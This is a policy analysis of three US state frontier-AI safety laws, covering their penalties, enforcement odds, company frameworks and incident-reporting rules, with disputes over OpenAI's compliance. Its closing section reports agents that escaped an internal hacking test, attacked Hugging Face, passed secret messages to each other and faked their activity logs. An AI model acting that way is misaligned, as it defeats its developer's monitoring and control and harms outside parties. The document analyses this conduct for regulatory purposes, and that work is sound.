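# Whether State AI Safety Laws Bind Frontier Developers: Penalties, Enforcement and the Incentive to Defect

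## The three state laws and what it takes for a law to bind

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for companies that train the most powerful AI models. The largest of these companies must publish a document explaining how they assess and control the risk of a catastrophe, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

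California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) followed in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives both dates. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act) on 6 July 2026, according to the local radio report *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WGLT, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as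 sharing one core template.

A law like this binds a developer, in the sense that matters here, if it makes skipping a precaution worse for the company than taking it. Suppose a developer's published document promises three weeks of testing to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a rival is about to release a competing model. Cutting the tests to four days would bring the release forward by more than two weeks and gain the company customers and revenue. Many companies would run the full tests anyway because their staff believe in them or their customers ask for them, so the law makes a difference when those reasons aren't enough.

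### The statutes side by side

The table is based on the enacted texts in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from the AI law database AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The paragraphs after the table explain the terms.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois Act |
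|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large frontier developers | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
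| Further duties of large frontier developers | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus registration every two years and a share of the state's costs | Same as New York, but with yearly registration and a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
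| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Who may sue for the civil penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private right of action | Attorney General only; no private right of action |
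| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Penalty for failing to register | No register | $1,000 a day, which the office levies itself | $1,000 a day, which the agency levies itself |

As of early December 2026, only SB 53 is in force, so any evidence of how companies behave under a law of this kind has to come from California. Some published summaries disagree with the table. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists a 15-day reporting deadline for Illinois, but the enrolled act sets it at 72 hours.

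### What the terms mean

All three laws define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

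It is hard to establish how many companies the laws cover. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 listed three models above the threshold of 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that the laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That count is better read as a minimum, because Epoch AI has to estimate from public information, developers seldom publish their training totals, and the statutes also count every later round of training. California's legislature evidently saw this difficulty, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with a preference for definitions that outsiders can verify. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large frontier developers that register. These lists will help from 2027, but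 they will omit any company that believes it is below the threshold.

Catastrophic risk has a long definition with two halves, and a risk must satisfy both. The first half concerns scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second half concerns what the model does in that incident:

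- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the two halves as alternatives, which would make the concept far broader than it is. A cyberattack that costs a hospital chain $200 million and injures nobody falls outside it. A fall in a company's share price, however large, also falls outside it, because all three statutes exclude lost equity value from damage. They also exclude risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

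Each law centres on the frontier AI framework, a document setting out the developer's technical and organisational procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside evaluators. The company decides what to write on each topic, and the law then requires it to comply with what it wrote. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But a company that writes its own commitments can limit its obligations by promising little.

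A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a company to pay to the state. It requires no criminal conviction, sends nobody to prison, and does not compensate anyone who was harmed. The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, elected in all three states, and decides which cases to pursue. A private right of action lets someone outside government sue over a breach of a statute. New York and Illinois expressly rule one out, and California reserves the penalty to its Attorney General. A customer, competitor or campaign group that spots a broken promise can therefore complain but cannot bring the penalty case. California does let safety staff sue on their own behalf if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

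### From violation to cost

The developer in the earlier example wants to cut its testing from three weeks to four days. Several things have to go wrong for the company, one after another, before the law makes that a bad choice.

For the law to bind, the shortened test has to count as a violation. It does if the framework promised three weeks of testing, but a four-day test might comply with a promise of "appropriate" testing. Someone who can act on the violation then has to learn of it. Anyone can check online whether a framework exists, but only the people who ran an internal test, and those they tell, know how long it lasted. The attorney general has to decide to sue, and win. The company's resulting losses have to be large compared with what it gained by releasing early. Finally, the law has to be in force when all this happens, which may be years after the release. A company that expects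 federal law to displace the state law (called preemption), or a court to strike it down, will take the threat less seriously.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chances multiply:

expected cost = V × D × S × L × C

Here V is the chance that the conduct counts as a violation, D the chance that the state discovers it, S the chance that the attorney general sues and wins, L the chance that the law survives until then, and C the cost to the company if all four happen. The law gives the company a reason to keep its promise when this figure exceeds what the company would gain by breaking that promise.

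Some invented numbers show how quickly the product shrinks. If V is 0.8, D is 0.5, S is 0.25 and L is 0.8, the product is 0.08, and the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $80,000. If the violation takes place deep inside the company and the chance of discovery, D, is only 0.05, the expected cost drops to $8,000, even though the other probabilities and the fine are unchanged.

The formula simplifies in one important way, by ignoring how the links affect each other. A vague duty makes an attorney general less willing to sue, because the case is easier to lose. A low maximum fine has the same effect, since a difficult technical lawsuit may cost the state more than it could recover. Publicity makes both a lawsuit and commercial damage to the company more likely. Deterrence also depends on the company's own estimate of these chances when it makes the decision, so an attorney general's readiness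 to sue doesn't deter a company that has seen no sign of it.

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a similar test for any AI rule, in which policymakers ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. Its example of something hard to observe is whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments, which is almost word for word the central duty in the three state laws. The paper argues that enforcing such duties depends on whistleblowers, audits or investigations, which take more resources and catch fewer violations.

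The same paper argues that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, so money spent on detection may do more good than a higher fine. This doesn't follow from the formula above, where doubling D has the same effect as doubling C. It is an empirical claim from the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime and punishment. The claim probably applies in part to companies, but a corporation with a legal department is better able than most individual offenders to look up the maximum fine and calculate the expected penalty. The probability of punishment also can't rise above 1, while legislators can keep raising a fine. Even if every chance in the formula were 1, a first violation would cost at most $1 million in civil penalties under any of these laws. Any further cost would have to come from additional violations, legal fees, lost business or other statutes.

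*Mapping AI Policy* also makes the more encouraging point that rules are easier to enforce in a concentrated industry, because the state has fewer companies to watch and those companies have reputations to protect. Frontier AI is extremely concentrated, so a state office can keep track of the handful of firms without a large inspectorate, provided it has some way to find out what happens inside them.

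### Strict duties and strong enforcement

How strict a duty is and how strongly the state enforces it are separate matters, though discussions of these laws often conflate them. Strictness depends on what the duty demands, so a 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. A legislature can tighten a duty without changing its enforcement, meaning what is likely to happen to a company that misses the deadline.

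A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, just as its larger rivals must. But in all three statutes, the civil penalty for breaking those duties applies only to large frontier developers. If a well-funded start-up trained a frontier model and then concealed an incident, it would be breaking the law, but none of the three laws would fine it, though other statutes might.

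Comparisons between states go wrong for the same reason. In autumn 2025, before New York's bill was signed, the Future of Privacy Forum judged that SB 53 had more detailed requirements and the RAISE Act had stricter enforcement. New York's bill then also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendment removed that prohibition and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum fines by 90%. The two laws are now hard to rank. New York has the shorter deadline, the higher cap for repeat violations, and a permanent office that can write rules and charge its costs to the companies it oversees. California's law protects employees who report violations, which New York's does not. If the hard part of enforcement is finding out what happens inside a company, California's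 law may be better enforced despite its smaller fines.

Enforcement can also change without any change to a law's text. On 17 November 2026 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported the announcement and added that the new office in the Department of Financial Services had opened registration ahead of the 1 January deadline. The announcement made no duty in the RAISE Act stricter, but it presumably raised the chance that someone would sue over a breach. It is hard to tell by how much, because the unit also has other work. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting residents' safety and privacy from AI harms in general.

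Enforcement matters more for these three laws than for most regulation, because they require little that the leading companies were not already doing. The California and New York statutes include a legislative finding that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily. CSIS observes that the more demanding state proposals failed, while the modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins told clients with compliance programmes for California and New York to expect only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin in 2028. A developer that always meant to run its three weeks of tests has some extra paperwork, but one that is tempted to stop after four days now faces a possible consequence for breaking a promise it had already made in public. The laws'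 effect on that developer's conduct depends on how real the consequence is.

If the consequence is not real, the law could do harm. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that a rule nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than no rule, since it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens the companies that comply while others ignore it. In the testing example, the company that keeps its word releases its model more than two weeks after the company that breaks it, though both have published frameworks saying that the tests took place.

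## What counts as breaking the law

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer for four kinds of failure. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the list:

1. The developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document. The documents are the frontier AI framework, material revisions to it, the transparency report for each new model, and the summaries of risk from internal use that go to the Office of Emergency Services. Because the word is "compliant", a document that appears on time with a required part missing also counts.
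2. The developer makes a false or misleading statement of a kind the law prohibits.
3. The developer fails to report a critical safety incident.
4. The developer fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A good-faith exception protects statements that were both honest and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who believes all tests are complete and announces it without asking the testing team might therefore lose the protection.

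The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework and skips a test has still failed to comply with it. One decision can also lead to several violations. The developer that promised three weeks of testing and stopped after four days has broken its framework. If it then tells the public that it ran its full tests, it has probably made a prohibited statement too.

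New York and Illinois impose the same core duties as California and also require registration. Illinois requires audits as well. A company that reports an ordinary incident five days after discovering it meets California's deadline but probably misses the shorter one in the other two states. The Illinois framework duty starts a year after the rest of the act, so during 2027 a company can break Illinois law by hiding an incident or misleading the public, but not by ignoring its framework.

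### A standard the company writes

The duty to follow the framework is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating how a company handles a dangerous model, and the company decides what that duty requires. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic listed in the statute. The state sets no thresholds of its own and does not approve the framework.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, designated OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 when it published the document in May 2026. Some of its sentences would be easy to break and others almost impossible:

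| Subject | What OpenAI wrote | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | It "may" seek their input | Nothing; a company that never asks still complies |
| Risk tiers | It uses them "where appropriate and practicable" | Ignoring the tiers when using them was clearly practicable |
| Tests before release | Covered models undergo a set of evaluations | Releasing a covered model without them |
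| Decision to release | It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds sufficient safeguards | Releasing a model after judging its risk unacceptable |
| Revisions | It publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | Missing the deadline |

Even under the promise about releases, which looks like the strongest, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. To prove a violation, the state would need evidence that OpenAI had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. The state would find it much harder to challenge a judgment that was merely too optimistic.

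OpenAI also still uses an older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is more demanding in places than its 2026 framework but which it did not designate under the law. Under the older document, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2026 framework defines its top cybersecurity tier in almost the same words but contains no promise to halt development at that tier.

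SB 53 could still apply to the older document, since a false claim to have followed it could be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. An attorney general might also argue that the newer framework incorporates the older document, because OpenAI wrote that the two together describe its practices. That case would be harder to make than one based on a plain promise in the designated framework.

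Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. When it announced the framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out safety measures. Companies have reasons to keep two documents, since a legal text has to use statutory definitions and a research policy may need to change quickly. But the arrangement also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the document where breaking them carries less legal risk.

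### Loosening a promise before it binds

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require advance notice or state approval. It also sets no minimum standard for the promises in a framework or for the justification for changing them.

Suppose the developer that promised three weeks of testing learns on 1 March that a rival will release a model on the 10th. On 2 March it shortens the promise to four days and publishes the new version, explaining that competitors test for less time. It tests for four days and releases its model on the 8th. The section forbids none of this. The company has complied with its framework, although the framework now requires much less testing.

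The law is less clear if the company changes the text on 2 March, releases the model on 8 March and publishes the revision at the end of the month. The 30-day period seems to permit the delay, but the company must both publish a framework and comply with it, so an attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it. The company must also publish a transparency report by the release date, summarising the steps it took to fulfil the framework, and that report could mislead readers if it left them thinking the old promise still applied. The company can easily avoid these problems by publishing the change before the release. If it releases the model first and rewrites the promise afterwards, it has broken the framework that applied at the time.

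Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes Anthropic's view that under SB 53 a company's transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate because the law makes any such change visible, which may embarrass the company or alarm its customers and staff. But the law does not prevent a company from abandoning its commitments.

Anthropic itself made the best-known retreat of the year when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if its models approached the next level of capability before it could put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also changed a demanding security standard, meant to prevent state-backed theft of a model, from a commitment by Anthropic to a recommendation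 for the whole industry. The news site Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Observers disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund point out that the policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that the company would ever have paused. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

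Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary, and its legal framework is a separate document, so SB 53's amendment rule did not govern the change. Anthropic would have satisfied the rule anyway, because the company published the new text and its reasons together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. Revision has become routine, though the dates alone don't show whether those versions loosened or tightened the policy.

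One of Anthropic's arguments for the change also applies to legally binding frameworks. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. A fine for ignoring those safeguards would strengthen that reason. A developer can avoid the obligation by disputing that its model crossed the threshold, without changing its commitments.

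### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as the company's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

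The dispute is about a table in the Preparedness Framework. Each row lists a capability level, its associated risk, and the safeguards for that risk. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections "against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. Misalignment here means that a model deceives its developer or works against its developer's intentions. The safeguards column sets no further condition. But the risk column describes a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

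The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, which requires the protections for any model with High capability. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the protections only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

The heading of the safeguards column gives OpenAI's reading some support. It describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", which suggests that each one answers a risk in the column beside it, and the only misalignment risk there involves autonomy. But the safeguards column's text uses the word "require" and doesn't mention autonomy, and a company that wanted a condition could easily have written one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay written before the dispute by an outsider with no stake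 in this release, tentatively supports the Midas Project's reading. It summarised the row as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards at the High level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and lost coherence between stages. But a US government testing centre saw the model keep producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Neither result settles whether the model could have carried out a long attack on its own.

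OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not reliably measure this. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the safeguards on either reading. The company also conceded that it reviewed the model's internal activity only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it.

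The state would still have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time. OpenAI did not designate the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework until May. Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework's commitments as binding under California law in a February article, but called the same document voluntary in a July follow-up. If the Preparedness Framework was not OpenAI's legal framework in February, OpenAI needed another document that was, because the duty to publish a framework began on 1 January.

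The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no action over the release. The state sued OpenAI in November over a separate matter, a July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, and the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites other statutes. The accusation therefore had not led to a ruling on what the framework meant.

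OpenAI could have avoided the argument by adding the words about autonomy to its framework before the release and publishing its reason for the change. Instead, it explained in the system card what it had meant and promised to make the wording clearer in future versions. If a company can describe a change as a clarification, it may not have to publish a revised framework within 30 days.

### The missing risk tiers

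The Midas Project made another accusation in September, this time about the framework OpenAI had designated under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6, the earlier preview of GPT-5.6, or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

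OpenAI's framework does not explicitly commit the company to publishing a tier for every model. The Midas Project has a better argument under the statute, which requires a large developer to summarise in its transparency report the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. A report without those summaries does not comply, regardless of what the framework says about tiers.

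The omission is more serious for some risks than for others. For cybersecurity, OpenAI published a rating of Critical for Astra under its older system, and the definitions almost match, so readers lose little more than a label. Harmful manipulation, another category in the framework, is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The accusation is strongest on loss of control, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and the older system has no equivalent category. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates this risk. If it made an estimate for these models, it should have published a summary, and if it made none, it may have broken the framework. OpenAI could still argue that evidence elsewhere in its safety documents amounts to a summary, even without the heading or the tier.

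### Transparency without a duty to be safe

Both accusations concern promises and paperwork. None of the three laws requires a model to be safe, or a launch to wait until it is. New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have come closest, but the state dropped it in March 2026. A developer can find that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, publish that finding and still release the model, provided its framework allows it. Other laws might make the company liable for any resulting harm, but SB 53 would not stop the release. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic's new policy could similarly let the company report that risk is unacceptably high and still justify deployment.

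California's legislators wrote in the act's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, that they intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The act does not make due care an obligation, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes too far when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Courts can instead evaluate whether a company published its framework, followed it and told the truth about it.

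ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving it to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Defenders answer that critics are judging the law by a purpose it doesn't have. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a team at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from the dilemma that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for certainty, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, while government bodies check what they claim. The Carnegie team calls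 the law a first step and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

The two Midas Project accusations give this defence some support. A small nonprofit with no power to demand documents compared what OpenAI had promised with what it published and found discrepancies specific enough to argue about. This was not entirely due to the law, because OpenAI was publishing safety documents before SB 53 existed. But the framework OpenAI wrote partly for SB 53 has a category for loss of control that its voluntary framework lacks, and without that category nobody could have noticed that the assessment was missing.

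The laws are much stronger on disclosure than on verification. In California, companies write the summaries that the state receives, and SB 53 provides for no routine audit to check them against what happened inside the company. Illinois will require outside audits, but not until 2028. Making a framework binding may also make it less informative, because the Attorney General can enforce a precise commitment much more easily than a vague one. If lawyers respond by replacing "will" with "may", the framework becomes easier to comply with, and legislators learn less from it about which precautions work.

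## Incident reports and what they leave out

The Midas Project could check OpenAI's promises against its safety documents because both were online. Outsiders have nothing to compare when something goes wrong during training or an internal test. The state will normally learn of such a failure only if an employee, a victim or the company comes forward. All three state laws therefore require developers to report critical safety incidents. In the expected-cost formula, a report raises D, the chance that the state discovers a violation. A large developer that hides a reportable incident also commits another violation. But the duty to report covers only events that meet the statutory definition.

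### Four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Model weights, in the first row below, are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Kind of incident | Key wording | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or removing them, "that results in death or bodily injury" | Someone gets at the weights and a person is hurt as a result |
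| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | One of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | A model escapes control and a person is hurt as a result |
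| Deception | A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring | Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" |

Theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control are reportable only after harm has occurred. If a spy copies the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon, the theft isn't reportable until somebody is hurt. If a model escapes its developer and destroys $900 million of property without injuring anyone, that isn't reportable either, unless the model also deceived the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the loss-of-control category as including major property damage, but the enacted text mentions only death and bodily injury.

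California's legislators narrowed the definition of an incident to address opponents' concerns. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the month the bill became law, lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

As a result, the duty to report is clearest for incidents that officials would hear about anyway. If an AI-run attack killed 60 people, officials would learn of the deaths without a report, although a report might be how they learned that a model was involved. If a model deceives its own developer in a test environment, outsiders may see no sign of it. Reports of deception are therefore the most likely to give the state new information, but that category also has the most conditions, and the company is the first to judge whether an event meets them.

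### Deadlines and recipients

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both deadlines use the same definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a dangerous model, but nobody is hurt yet and the model has deceived no one, the event doesn't meet that definition and neither deadline applies.

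Because the 15 days run from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly may not have to report an incident until long after it happens. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's act reduce this problem a little. Both start the 72-hour reporting period as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

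The law firm Alston & Bird reads California's duty as covering only incidents that the developer definitely knows about. On that reading, when the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer finds falsified logs on 1 March that strongly suggest a reportable deception, and confirms it on 20 March. The developer would have to report by 4 March in New York and Illinois, but could wait until 4 April in California.

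This difference may shrink once the other two laws take effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to design their incident response around the strictest timeline. A company that has already reported an incident to Illinois gains little by waiting another month to report it to California.

The states also differ in who receives the report, which affects enforcement because only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. Illinois developers must report to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency. New York's new office receives the report and must consider passing it on to the Attorney General. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies but has no duty to do so, so a report could stay with an agency that cannot sue. According to the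 Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

The report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute doesn't require the company to submit logs, explain the cause or describe any fixes. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

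### Confidential summaries and the annual report

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not an incident has occurred. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state has to agree. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the underlying assessments public, but the legislature replaced publication with confidential summaries.

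The summaries could partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. A company that keeps losing control of its test models ought to consider this when it assesses the risk of using them, and its summary might then mention the problem. But the company only has to summarise its assessment, not list individual failures. It also writes the summary itself, and no outsider can see whether a particular failure appears in it.

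All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Secrecy is useful because a report might describe a security hole that an attacker could use, and companies will probably write more frankly if journalists and competitors can't request what they write. But it also means outsiders can't check whether a company reported at all.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first equivalent is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. These reports may not reveal much, because the laws cover so few companies that almost any detail could identify the company involved. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious incidents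 fell outside the legal definition, or that companies broke the law by not reporting them.

There is little public evidence yet of how companies use the system. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where developers and the public file reports, gives no count of reports received. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

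### The Hugging Face attack

The hearing was about an attack that tested the definition in July 2026, about six months after the law took effect. Hundreds of AI agents, programs in which a model acts on its own to pursue a task, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice.

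Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been running an internal test of how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. State officials agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

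For most of the definition this is clearly right:

- Theft or tampering: nobody has alleged that an intruder reached the weights of OpenAI's models, and there was no known injury.
- Catastrophic harm: the attack did involve the right kind of behaviour, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But no known damage came anywhere near $1 billion, and nobody is known to have died or been hurt.
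- Loss of control: OpenAI did lose control of its models, but again without a known injury.

Deception is a closer question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Activity logs are one of the main ways a developer can see what its agents have done, so faking them looks very much like using a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring, even if the agents' larger aim was to steal the test answers.

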